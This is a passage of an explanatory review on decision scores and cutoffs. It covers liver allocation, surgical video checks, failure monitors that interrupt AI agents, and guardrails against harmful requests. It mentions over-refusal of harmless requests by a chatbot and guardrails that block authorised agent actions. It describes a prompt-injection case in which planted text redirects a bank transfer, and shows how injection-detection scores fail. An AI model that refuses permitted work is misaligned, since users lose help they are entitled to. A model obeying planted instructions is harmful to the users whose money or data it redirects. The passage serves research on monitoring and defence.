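In October 2022, NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score to try to correct the problem with cancer. In May 2023 it also removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the models for other patients. It responded to the criticism about age by defending the scheme as a way of making tough choices to save as many lives as possible. Some young adults can also get a liver through a separate priority scheme. The British Liver Trust says this scheme is for patients under 60 who have sudden, severe failure of an already diseased liver and a more than 50% chance of dying within a month. Of the patients registered in it, 77% were alive a year later.

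The health service then began a formal review and expected a final report by summer 2025. Later that year, NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) was still helping to evaluate and make any changes the review required, so that no patients would be disadvantaged.

Narayanan and colleagues accept the defenders' point that the scheme prevents more deaths than the old system, though they suspect this is because it measures need better or because hospitals now share livers nationally. The scheme has a five-year limit partly because longer follow-up data were not readily available. Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting better data or adjusting the score until the ages of recipients match what the public considers fair. The remedy they like least is removing age from the calculation. Counting whole lifetimes would put the 30-year-old far ahead of the 65-year-old, which some people would also consider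 unfair.

### Setting a cutoff when experts disagree

Some scores predict experts' judgements, which differ, rather than an outcome doctors can agree on, such as death. In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) studied this problem in gallbladder removal surgery. Before placing the first clip, the surgeon should see the "critical view of safety": the area is clear of fat and fibrous tissue, the lower third of the gallbladder is free, and exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. A surgeon who misreads the anatomy may injure the bile duct.

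The researchers built a program that scores the video. If the score is above a cutoff, the program confirms that the view is good enough. Otherwise, it prompts the surgeon to keep checking. The data came from 1,000 videos, each rated by three experts from a pool of 20. A video was insufficient if the majority found at least one of the three criteria missing. For 27% of the insufficient videos in the training set, one of the three experts had accepted the view. The researchers call these videos disputed.

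The usual method sets the cutoff so that the program falsely confirms about 10% of insufficient videos. On 300 test videos, the program met this target overall, falsely confirming 25 of the 238 insufficient videos. But it falsely confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed videos (21%), compared with 17 of the other 199 (9%).

Xiang and colleagues prove that this is expected if the three raters are drawn at random from the pool. A video that many experts would accept is more likely to get one favourable vote, and a program that has learned the experts' judgement gives it a higher score. Among all rules with the same average rate of false confirmations, the rule that confirms the largest number of sufficient videos therefore also confirms the largest number of disputed ones.

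Suppose there are 100 insufficient videos, 27 of them disputed, and the cutoff allows ten false confirmations, about 5.6 on disputed videos and 4.4 on the rest. If a better program halves the errors on undisputed videos to 2.2 and the hospital keeps the total at ten, the errors on disputed videos rise to 7.8, and their rate goes from 21% to 29%. The evidence that this happens in practice is weaker than the proof. Among 11 versions of the program, the more accurate ones tended to make more errors on disputed videos, but the confidence interval was also consistent with no relationship. In the final test, the less accurate of two programs made more of these errors, 12 compared with 8.

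The program may sometimes be right and the panel wrong, since three votes are a small sample. Xiang and colleagues estimate that for a program about as accurate as theirs, a majority of the whole pool of experts would also fail 56% of the falsely confirmed disputed videos, compared with 23% for a perfect program. Panel error therefore explains more of the false confirmations as programs improve, though even then a large minority of experts would object to many of them.

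I think a false confirmation is probably more harmful in a disputed video, because surgeons can see for themselves that a hopeless view isn't ready but may believe a confirmation in a doubtful case. Limiting the average rate of false confirmations may therefore not be enough. In five of the eight disputed videos that the program falsely confirmed, the majority had not found that exactly two structures entered the gallbladder, the criterion most closely tied to mistaking one duct for another.

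The researchers' solution is a stricter cutoff. They choose the lowest one at which statistical tests support a 10% error limit for all insufficient videos, disputed videos, several groups defined by country or equipment maker, and confirmations that come too early. They need to know which videos are disputed when they set the cutoff, but not during an operation. To support a 10% limit with 90% confidence, the calibration data must contain at least 22 disputed videos, because a program with a true error rate of 10% would make no mistakes on 22 videos slightly less than 10% of the time. A 1% limit would require 230 disputed videos, and the training set had 135.

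In the test, the stricter cutoff reduced false confirmations of disputed videos from eight to two, but it also reduced the share of sufficient videos that the program confirmed on time from 35% to 10%. About half of all confirmations were wrong with either cutoff (25 of 54 with the usual one and 7 of 15 with the stricter one). A confirmation raised the chance of a good view from 21%, the share of test videos that were sufficient, to only a little over 50%, so a surgeon would still have to check. No surgeon has used the program in an operation. The researchers tried several other ways of turning its scores into decisions, but none separated sufficient videos from disputed ones any better.

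## Failure scores and interventions in AI agents

Developers of AI agents commonly use a failure score to decide when to interrupt an agent's work. As the agent works through a task step by step, a second model, called the monitor, reads the record so far and estimates the probability that the agent will fail. If the estimate is above a cutoff, the system may undo the last action (a rollback), add a warning, hand the task to a stronger model or a person, or stop.

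AI agents are well suited to testing whether a failure score is enough for deciding whether to intervene, because a developer, unlike a hospital, can run the same case with and without the intervention.

### An accurate monitor that did harm

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict failure. They trained it on 7,636 steps of agents' work, each labelled with the final result of the task. On tasks it had not seen, its AUROC was 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure was above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or carried out the action and added a warning that the task was likely to fail. An agent could take up to 15 actions and receive up to three interventions per task.

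The researchers tested agents built on three language models. HotpotQA consists of questions that need facts from several sources, and they used 100 of them. GAIA contains tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information online, and they used 30. ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of household chores, and they used 202 of its tasks. They tried both interventions with calibrated and uncalibrated scores, which makes four versions of the monitor for each agent:

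| Tasks | Agent | Success without the monitor | Success with it (worst and best version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% to 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% to 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% to 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
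| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

Vasudev and colleagues summarise the effects as ranging from a loss of 26 percentage points, for MiniMax-M2.1 on HotpotQA, to a gain of 2.8, for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld. MiniMax-M2.1 lost even more on GAIA, at least 30 points with every version, although 30 tasks give only a rough estimate. The 2.8-point gain is also uncertain because an experiment of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more. The researchers therefore treat it as evidence of a positive effect, not as a precise figure.

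On HotpotQA, all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, on questions the agent would otherwise have answered correctly right away. One question asked which star of the television series *Roseanne* is in the film *Scream 2*. The agent's first answer was right, but the monitor interrupted and the agent started a search. The search triggered more interruptions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax-M2.1, the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

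Moving the cutoff didn't solve the problem. With Qwen-3-8B on HotpotQA, the best of six cutoffs from 0.4 to 0.9 gave a success rate of 54%, compared with 57% for the agent alone. Interrupting at random steps, as often as the monitor did, gave 49%, close to the monitor's 51% at the usual cutoff. Even a perfect monitor that interrupted only the attempts that were going to fail would have raised success on HotpotQA by just 4 to 8 points, because few of those attempts recovered after an interruption.

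Running each question twice and keeping the better attempt would have gained 7 to 11 points, but only with a perfect judge of finished attempts. When one attempt had succeeded and the other had failed, the monitor picked the successful one in only 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B.

### Recoveries and disruptions

Vasudev and colleagues explain these results with three rates. Let p be the share of tasks on which the agent fails when left alone. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and the disruption rate d is the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

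pr − (1 − p)d.

This is positive when pr > (1 − p)d. Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(r + d) > d, so intervening helps when

p > d / (r + d).

The formula has the same form as the cutoff C/(B + C), where the benefit B is the recovery rate and the cost C is the disruption rate.

The researchers recommend estimating the three rates in a small pilot before turning a monitor on. In their pilot, with Qwen-3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was 12% and d was 56%, so the threshold was 0.56/0.68, or about 82%. The agent alone failed 89% of the time, which is above the threshold, so the intervention should help by about 4.5 points. On all 202 tasks, the four versions gained between 1.1 and 2.8 points.

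The opposite happened on HotpotQA. In one run of 100 questions, Qwen-3-8B alone answered 58 correctly. The intervention made 11 of those answers wrong and corrected 7 of the other 42, so d was 19%, r was 17% and the threshold was 53%. The agent's failure rate of 42% was below the threshold, and the intervention reduced the number of correct answers from 58 to 54.

The condition is true by definition, since an intervention helps if it rescues more tasks than it spoils. A pilot that runs every task with and without the intervention gives the same answer when the two success rates are compared. The formula would be more useful than this comparison if a company could measure r and d on one kind of task and apply them to another with a different failure rate, but the researchers have not tested this and think it would probably be unreliable.

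A pilot of 50 tasks is also small. The percentages are consistent with 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions in 150 attempts, three per task. If recoveries and disruptions were equally likely, a split at least this favourable would occur about one time in nine. The rates reported for the other benchmarks are harder to trust. An appendix lists 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM-4.7 on HotpotQA and GAIA combined, which should have clearly raised the agent's success rate, but no version of the monitor raised it on either benchmark.

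All three rates are averages over a whole deployment, so a company can use them to decide whether to turn the monitor on, but not which tasks to interrupt. Even when a deployment passes the test, the intervention will cause some tasks to fail that would have succeeded. There may also be a group of tasks that the intervention would keep from failing in a deployment that does not pass.

### Replaying an agent to the same point

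To choose an action for a single case, a developer needs to know what each action would have achieved from the same point. Ordinary logs, like patients' records, show only the outcome of the action taken.

Zhang and colleagues fill this gap by replaying the agent. They restart the simulation, repeat the recorded actions up to a chosen step and check that every step matches the original. From that point they try each available action, which is to let the agent continue, hand the task over, or quit. This gives them the outcome of all three actions for the same case. They replay agents only to collect data for training and testing. In use, the controller, the program that chooses the action, reads the record so far and chooses once.

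Their main experiment used ALFWorld and two small agents, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A handoff passed the task to an expert planner built into the simulation. Success was worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and the researchers subtracted 0.05 for a handoff and 0.01 for each step. Because the outcomes depend partly on chance, they ran the actions five times from 72 of the points. The best action changed at only three of them.

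The failure score predicted failure reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.74 and an average calibration error of 0.06. But when the score was above 0.7, handing over was the best action in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. These two groups were mixed together throughout that range, so no cutoff could separate them.

Recalibration did not reduce regret, as the argument about order-preserving corrections implies. Applying Platt scaling, which fits a smooth rising curve, to the agent's stated confidence cut the average calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret from routing on that score stayed at 0.318. Isotonic regression, which can give different cases the same score, raised the regret of the failure score from 0.358 to 0.462.

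### Changing what the score predicts

Zhang and colleagues then compared scores that differed only in what they predicted. All of them used the same learning method, the same procedure for choosing two cutoffs, and the same 26 facts about the record, such as the step number, the type of action and the agent's confidence. The last row of the table uses two predictions, so it needed a different rule for choosing the action.

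| What the model predicts | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail if it continues | 0.513 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 |
| Utility of handing over minus utility of continuing | 0.152 |
| Whether a handoff will succeed | 0.124 |
| Utility of handing over | 0.094 |
| Utility of continuing and utility of handing over | 0.069 |

Predicting the utility of handing over instead of failure removed more than 80% of the regret. The second prediction in the last row added little, so most of the regret came from predicting the wrong quantity, not from using a single number. This also held in a second set of runs with six decision points spread across each attempt, where the regret fell from 0.295 to 0.098. In those runs, the usual method, routing on the failure score, did slightly worse than handing over every time.

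The advantage of handing over was a worse target than its utility, probably because the agent had a third action, quitting. The advantage is what matters when there are only two actions. Suppose that continuing is worth 0.3 and handing over 0.8 in one case, while in another they are worth −0.9 and −0.4. The advantage of handing over is 0.5 in both cases, but the second task is better abandoned. The utility of handing over distinguishes the two cases.

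A single number worked less well when the help was weaker. In six runs, the expert took only two steps and then stopped. A score trained on the utility of that intervention had a regret of 0.316, worse than the failure score's 0.232, while the pair of predictions reached 0.106. These figures are rough because there were only six runs. But an expert that can finish almost any task that is still possible favours a single number, because a low value for the handoff then also means that the agent is unlikely to succeed alone.

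### A test with a real handoff

The planner in these experiments is an oracle expert, with access to solutions that no real helper would have. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a further test on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over after a handoff. They trained the controllers beforehand on replays with the same handoff and made no changes during the test. The best controller took the facts about the record directly as input and was trained on the outcomes of the different actions.

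| Policy | Handed over | Succeeded | Failed | Quit | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Route on the failure score | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% | −0.146 |
| Controller trained on action outcomes | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 0.020 |
| Quit at the first step | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | −0.010 |

The controller handed over fewer tasks than routing on the failure score did, but it succeeded more often. Its success rate was also higher than when every task was handed to GPT-5.4, perhaps because the small agents can finish some tasks that GPT-5.4 fails.

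The controller's average utility was only 0.030 higher than that of quitting every task at the first step, partly because the penalty for failure was heavy. If the penalty were half as large and the controller made the same choices, its average utility would be about 0.15, while that of quitting would still be −0.01.

The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better handoffs and how much from knowing when to stop. Separating the two would require fixing the number of handoffs or adding a comparison with a controller that could only continue or quit. The two main policies also differed in their inputs as well as their training targets, since one used a single score and the other used 26 facts. Only the comparison with the oracle expert isolates the effect of the training target, and Zhang and colleagues list repeating it with a real handoff as future work.

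All this evidence comes from agents with 7 or 8 billion parameters doing simulated chores. Much stronger agents may fail for different reasons, and a handoff may rescue a different share of their tasks.

### Where the gain shrinks

The advantage over routing on the failure score was much smaller on the other three benchmarks. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments, regret fell from 0.245 to 0.169. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, it fell from 0.423 to 0.394. On HotpotQA it fell from 0.436 to 0.417, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

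In the intervention on GSM8K and HotpotQA, the same model worked out its answer again with the help of a calculation or a search. A small gain could mean that this second attempt was too weak to be worth choosing carefully, or that the failure score was already nearly enough for the decision. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues replaced the second attempt with one that always gave the right answer, then retrained the controllers. The gain rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA. This suggests that the weak intervention limited the gain on GSM8K, while on HotpotQA the failure score already contained most of the information needed for the decision.

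However, the experiment can't prove this, because its intervention always produces a right answer, which makes the failure score sufficient for choosing the action. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −0.5, and intervening subtracts 0.1. Intervening therefore always scores 0.9, while continuing scores 1 − 1.5p on average, where p is the true probability of failure, so it is best to intervene whenever p is above 1/15. Any remaining advantage must come from better estimates of p or better cutoffs.

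### Restarting after a predicted failure

Later research on software agents shows how much an alarm's value depends on what follows it. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a monitor to stop agents that were likely to fail at repairing real software. After an alarm, the same model restarted from scratch in one version. In the other, it could look at the code changes from the stopped attempt and use or ignore them.

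With a monitor set to stop about a quarter of the attempts that would have succeeded, restarting from nothing raised the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to only 66.8%. Offering the earlier changes raised it to 71.8%. The percentages correspond to these numbers of attempts, out of 500:

| After the alarm | Would have failed, now succeeded (of 114) | Would have succeeded, now failed (of 80) | Net gain |
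|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from nothing | 23 | 22 | 1 |
| Restart with the earlier changes available | 33 | 7 | 26 |

Both versions had the same alarms, so the monitor's accuracy can't explain the difference. For the stopped attempts, the condition p > d/(r + d) gives a threshold of 58% for restarting from nothing and 23% for restarting with the earlier changes. About 59% of the stopped attempts would have failed, so restarting from nothing was barely worthwhile, while keeping the earlier changes made a restart clearly worthwhile. Restarting with the earlier changes also used more computation, adding 44% to the total compared with 18% for restarting from nothing.

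Wang and colleagues also tested a system in which a stronger model sends the agent corrections while it works. The corrections raised the success rate of the weaker Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2% to 52.4%, but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%. This agrees with the finding that interruptions do more harm to agents that usually succeed. The evidence comes from one benchmark with 100 test problems. The monitor also still predicts failure, and was not trained to predict which attempts a restart would rescue.

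A failure score is much closer to enough when the only alternative to continuing is to stop and save the computation, because stopping has about the same benefit in every case. With a limit of 5% on the share of good attempts stopped, the monitor saved between 15% and 20% of the computation for four agents. *Learn then Bet* (2026) similarly uses a monitor that learns under a budget for false alarms. With a small coding agent, it reduced the text the agent processed by 34% and stopped 14% of the good attempts.

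### Errors that agents correct themselves

Intervening may be unnecessary even when a monitor correctly detects an error. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,403 errors in 1,259 records of agents using computers and websites. The agents corrected 725 of the errors without help. They corrected 55% of errors in desktop and browser tasks, typically within two steps, and 33% in a separate set of web tasks, typically within three steps.

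The rate at which agents corrected their errors also depended on the model. On tasks where all three tested desktop agents made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 44% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 64%. A company that measures recovery and disruption rates should therefore measure them again when it switches models.

Duan and colleagues built a program that predicts which errors an agent will correct on its own, and they suggest intervening on the rest. The program did better than existing monitors, but they didn't carry out any interventions, so the predictions again cover only what happens if nobody acts.

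Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, come closest to an independent check of the replay experiments. They gave an agent in ALFWorld outdated or missing information about its surroundings, then ran it twice from the same point, once with an extra action that refreshed the information. They separately counted the tasks that the refresh rescued and those it spoiled, because the average effect reflects only the difference between the two counts. A refresh that rescues 5 tasks in 100 and spoils 2 has the same average effect as one that rescues 30 and spoils 27, but choosing when to refresh could help far more in the second case.

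The researchers trained a router on these pairs to predict whether the information was faulty, whether the agent would succeed if it continued, and whether it would succeed after a refresh. They kept the first prediction separate so that signs of an error would not count as evidence that a refresh would help. In 300 test runs, the router raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33% and did not intervene in any run where the information was correct. The net gain was nine runs, and the researchers had introduced the faults themselves, so the result is better evidence that the method helps than of how much it helps.

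### When replay is impossible

Replay requires an environment that the developer can reset, but nobody can return a real customer to the middle of a conversation and try something else. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (*Knowing When to Intervene*, 2026) propose randomising instead. Each time the agent is about to take an action of a chosen kind, such as cancelling an order, the system tosses a fair coin to decide whether to review it first. As in a medical trial, comparing the final results with and without review shows how much review helps on average for that kind of action.

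One attempt can contain many coin tosses that each decide whether a review happens, so the effect of one review depends on what happens afterwards. For example, checking a cancellation matters less if a later review would catch the same mistake. Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimate the effect twice, once with later reviews left random and once with no later reviews. The second estimate is harder because few attempts happen to have no later reviews, and it needs extra assumptions about how the effect varies.

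The method was tested on three existing benchmarks. In a simulated shop, reviews raised the agent's success rate for several kinds of order handling. In a test of tool use, the effect varied by skill and by agent. These results are averages over groups of similar decisions, so where reviews seem to have no effect on a group, they may have made some tasks succeed and as many others fail.

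## Guardrail scores for AI tools and user requests

A guardrail is a program that checks what an AI model receives and what it does. It may score a user's request, the model's answer or a planned tool call, which is an action in another program, such as sending an email. It then lets the model go ahead, blocks it or passes the case on. The monitors in the agent experiments predicted whether a task would fail, but a guardrail also has to deal with tasks that would succeed and do harm.

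For years the usual choice was between answering and refusing. Companies can now also have the model answer in part, ask the user to confirm, revise its plan, leave the request to a less capable model or bring in a person. The right choice depends on several facts, which a single risk score usually blends together:

| Fact | Choice that can depend on it |
|---|---|
| What the user intends | Answer or refuse |
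| How much harm the details could do | Answer fully or in general terms |
| Whether the user authorised an action | Carry it out or block it |
| Whether anyone could undo the action | Carry it out or ask for confirmation first |
| Whether someone is in danger now | Reply as usual or direct them to urgent help |

Suppose an agent is 95% sure that the user wants it to archive one folder, and also 95% sure that the user wants it to delete another. Asking for confirmation has a loss of 1, archiving the wrong folder has a loss of 5, and deleting the wrong one has a loss of 500. The expected loss from going ahead without asking is 0.25 for archiving and 25 for deleting, so the agent should ask only before deleting, even though both actions are equally likely to be a mistake.

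### Answering part of a question

OpenAI used to train its chatbots to refuse requests that seemed malicious and answer all others fully. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain why the company changed this. They asked o3, a model trained the old way, for the same technical details about igniting fireworks in two wordings. It fully answered one and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

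Questions like this are called dual-use, because the same answer could help someone prepare a firework display or build a bomb. The wording is weak evidence of what the person intends. Even a perfectly calibrated intent score would not be enough to choose a response, because it leaves out how much harm the details could do.

Suppose that, for each of two questions, 2% of the people who ask it are malicious. For a harmless user, a full answer is worth 1, a general answer 0.5 and a refusal 0. For a malicious user, a general answer does harm of 1, while a full answer does harm of 10 for the first question and 100 for the second.

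| | Full answer | General answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Second question | −1.02 | 0.47 | 0 |

The model should answer the first question fully and the second in general terms. If it could only answer fully or refuse, it would have to refuse the second, and the 98% of users who meant no harm would get no answer.

The new method, safe completion, judges the answer more than the user. During training, each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for safety, s, and another for helpfulness, h, and the reward is

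r = h × s.

A dangerous answer has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it earns little. The model does better by giving general information, or by explaining why it can't help and suggesting a safer alternative. Intent still counts in one situation. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to others.

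Yuan and colleagues aim for answers that are as helpful as possible while strictly following the safety policy, but multiplying the safety score (s) by the helpfulness score (h) doesn't quite enforce that. An answer with a minor violation scores 0.7 if s = 0.7 and h = 1, while a fully safe answer scores 0.6 if s = 1 and h = 0.6. This might help explain why, in a controlled experiment, the new method led to slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activities, though the researchers think these were mostly minor violations.

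That experiment compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which uses safe completions but differs from o3 in many other ways. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On dual-use questions, the new training made answers safer in the controlled experiment, and GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3.

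GPT-5 Thinking's remaining mistakes were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automatic grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale in the controlled experiment. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2. Better evidence comes from human reviewers who didn't know which model had written which answer. In the same experiment, they rated 90% of the new model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the other's, and found the new model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other's 30%. OpenAI ran all these tests on its own models.

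Later researchers have tried to improve refusals without changing when a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model towards explaining its refusal and offering something constructive.

### Switching to another model

Another option is to let a less capable model answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, classifiers check every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, along with everything the model reads, such as files and search results. The response to a flagged request depends on its subject:

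| Subject of the request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 may take over | Opus 4.8 may take over |
| Dual-use biology | No switch | Opus 5 takes over |
| Development of frontier language models | No switch | Opus 5 takes over |
| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

The same biology question can go directly to Opus 5 but not to Opus 5.5, because the danger depends partly on how capable the answering model is. OpenAI also ties its safeguards to capability. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" cyber capability.

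Switching a request to a weaker model usually inconveniences a harmless user less than refusing it, which justifies a lower cutoff. Anthropic set a very low cutoff when it released Claude Fable 5, and nearly all biology questions went to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to switch even questions that were very likely harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in testing. That figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the new classifier catches, although Anthropic says the classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research.

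Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist could send the same request, so a better reading of the text can't always tell them apart. Anthropic therefore runs a programme that verifies life-science organisations and gives them wider access.

OpenAI describes a different response for GPT-5.6, which is no longer its newest model. A flagged request goes through an additional automatic check, which takes time, before the system shows or withholds the answer. Users may get the option to retry with a faster, less capable model. If an account has recently sent many risky requests about biology or cybersecurity, the check may temporarily apply to all its requests, whatever their subject. Past requests are evidence of intent, but the check would also delay a security researcher who asks for a recipe. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a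 page for developers, instead describes an automatic switch to GPT-5.2 for some security requests. Both companies offer exemptions to approved professionals.

### Influence and authority

An agent that uses tools reads outside material, such as web pages and emails, where an attacker may have planted instructions. Some guardrails look for such attacks by measuring how strongly outside material influenced a planned action. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) shows how this measurement can mislead.

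Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The tool's output has to influence the transfer, but the user chose the recipient. If planted text makes the agent pay Mallory instead, outside material has also influenced the transfer, but without the user's permission.

The researchers tested a score that compares how strongly the user's request and outside material each support an action. It estimates each source's support by removing that source, and a lower score is a stronger sign of an attack. They reconstructed the score from the published description of a guardrail called CausalArmor because they couldn't get its code.

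They then built 24 cases involving bank transfers, emails, calendar invitations and new members of a Slack workspace. In one version of each case, the user supplied a detail that the action needed, and in the other, a legitimate tool supplied it. The action, its purpose and the user's permission stayed the same, but the score moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases. This happened with both language models used to calculate the score, Llama and Gemma.

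With Llama, the average score fell by 1.18 when the detail came from a tool. Replacing the action with one the user had not authorised lowered it by only another 0.53. With Gemma, the drops were 1.01 and 0.46.

To find out whether a better cutoff would help, Ahad and colleagues tried every cutoff that could change a decision. The table shows the original cutoff of zero and the best result without flagging any harmless action:

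| Model and cutoff | Authorised actions flagged (of 48) | Unauthorised actions flagged (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, zero | 30 | 36 |
| Llama, no harmless action flagged | 0 | 12 |
| Gemma, zero | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma, no harmless action flagged | 0 | 18 |

No cutoff separated the two groups cleanly, but the score still has some use because unauthorised actions scored worse on average. Ahad and colleagues conclude that the score is evidence of what shaped an action, and that a guardrail should check separately whether the user authorised it. They don't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. They constructed the 24 cases to isolate the source of a detail, and supplied the unauthorised actions themselves rather than letting an agent choose them.

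They also tested AgentWatcher, a guardrail that reasons about the meaning of the outside text. When that text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the text contradicted the user, it flagged all 48 actions, although the user's permission had not changed.

In a separate test with 200 inputs, AgentWatcher reduced successful attacks from 16% to 0%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 60% to 28%. That is two lost tasks for each attack prevented, so the guardrail is worthwhile only if a successful attack is more than twice as bad as a failed task. Attacks would presumably be much rarer in ordinary use, so more tasks would be lost for each attack prevented.

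Blocking an agent's actions can also help some tasks and spoil others. The researchers ran an agent on 14 tasks that included text contradicting the user. A guardrail, AttriGuard, reduced the number of runs with the unauthorised result from 17 of 70 to 2 of 70. It blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also blocked nine authorised actions, and in none of those cases did the agent go on to do what the user wanted. As with other interventions in an agent's work, the benefit depends on how many tasks recover and how many are spoiled.

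### Rules first, then a score

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) gives the score a smaller role. Its guardrail checks an agent's whole plan before the agent starts. Nine fixed rules check for problems such as missing permissions, irreversible actions and access to sensitive data, and rate the severity of each. Another check looks for passwords and other sensitive details. A calibrated score then uses nine features, such as the number of steps and the total cost, to estimate the probability that the plan is unsafe.

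The first matching row in this table determines the response:

| What the checks find | Response |
|---|---|
| Two or more critical problems | Block |
| One critical problem and a score of at least 0.75 | Block |
| One critical problem and a lower score | Ask the user to confirm |
| A high-severity problem | Ask the user to confirm |
| A medium-severity problem | Send the plan back for revision |
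| None of these, but a score of at least 0.70 | Ask the user to confirm |
| Anything else | Allow |

On 128 test plans, the score alone gave the right response for 19.5%, the rules alone for 36.7%, and the two together for 64.1%. The score did not help to detect unsafe plans. Adding it to the rules only changed the response for 35 plans from "confirm" to "block", all correctly. A simpler rule that blocked every plan with a critical problem would also have got those 35 right. The result therefore does not support using a score unless there were other plans with one critical problem for which the score correctly kept the response at "confirm".

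The researchers generated these plans from templates and treat the results as an upper limit on what to expect in practice. The paper gives both 64.1% and 66.7% for the same test and settings, and it divides 428 plans into groups of 300, 63 and 128, which add up to 491.

NEXUS did worse on 200 plans that the researchers wrote without matching the vocabulary of its rules. Its response was right for 43.5% of them according to the main results, or 48.5% according to the detailed breakdown. It never returned a request for revision, although that was the right response for 40 plans. GPT-4o, a general language model, was right 55.5% of the time but took over a second per plan, compared with a fraction of a millisecond for NEXUS.

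A plan may also lack the facts needed to tell a harmful task from a harmless one. AgentHarm is a set of harmful and harmless tasks that often require the same tools. Given only the list of tools, NEXUS flagged 70.5% of the harmful tasks and about 68% of the harmless ones, the latter calculated from its reported precision. It would need to read the user's request to do better.

Sometimes the risk of a step depends on an earlier one. Sending data to an outside address may be harmless unless the agent has just read a confidential file. In 95 invented conversations with patterns like this, NEXUS missed every dangerous step when it judged each step separately. With a record of earlier steps, it caught them all and raised no false alarms in 25 harmless conversations.

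### Conversations about mental health

Someone who describes a suicide attempt from ten years ago and someone who is thinking of suicide tonight may use similar words, but the second person needs urgent help. A person who threatens somebody else needs a third kind of response. A single "harm" score would group all three together, like the malicious and distressed senders in the earlier example with three outcomes.

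*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the work into three steps. A small model uses each message and the earlier conversation to label the message safe, self-harm or harm to others. If it detects a risk, a second model checks whether the danger is real and current, so that a figure of speech or a memory doesn't set off a crisis response. If the second model confirms the risk, the chatbot gets instructions for that kind of danger, based on clinical guidelines. These cover which questions to ask, what help to offer and how urgently to respond.

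The researchers tested this system in 662 simulated conversations, with and without the safety steps. Five psychologists rated the conversations without knowing which version they were reading. The system detected 92% of the conversations with a risk and correctly left alone 85% of the safe ones. The estimated chance of a suitable response to a risk rose from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat, mostly because fewer responses did too little. Overreactions became slightly more common with Qwen.

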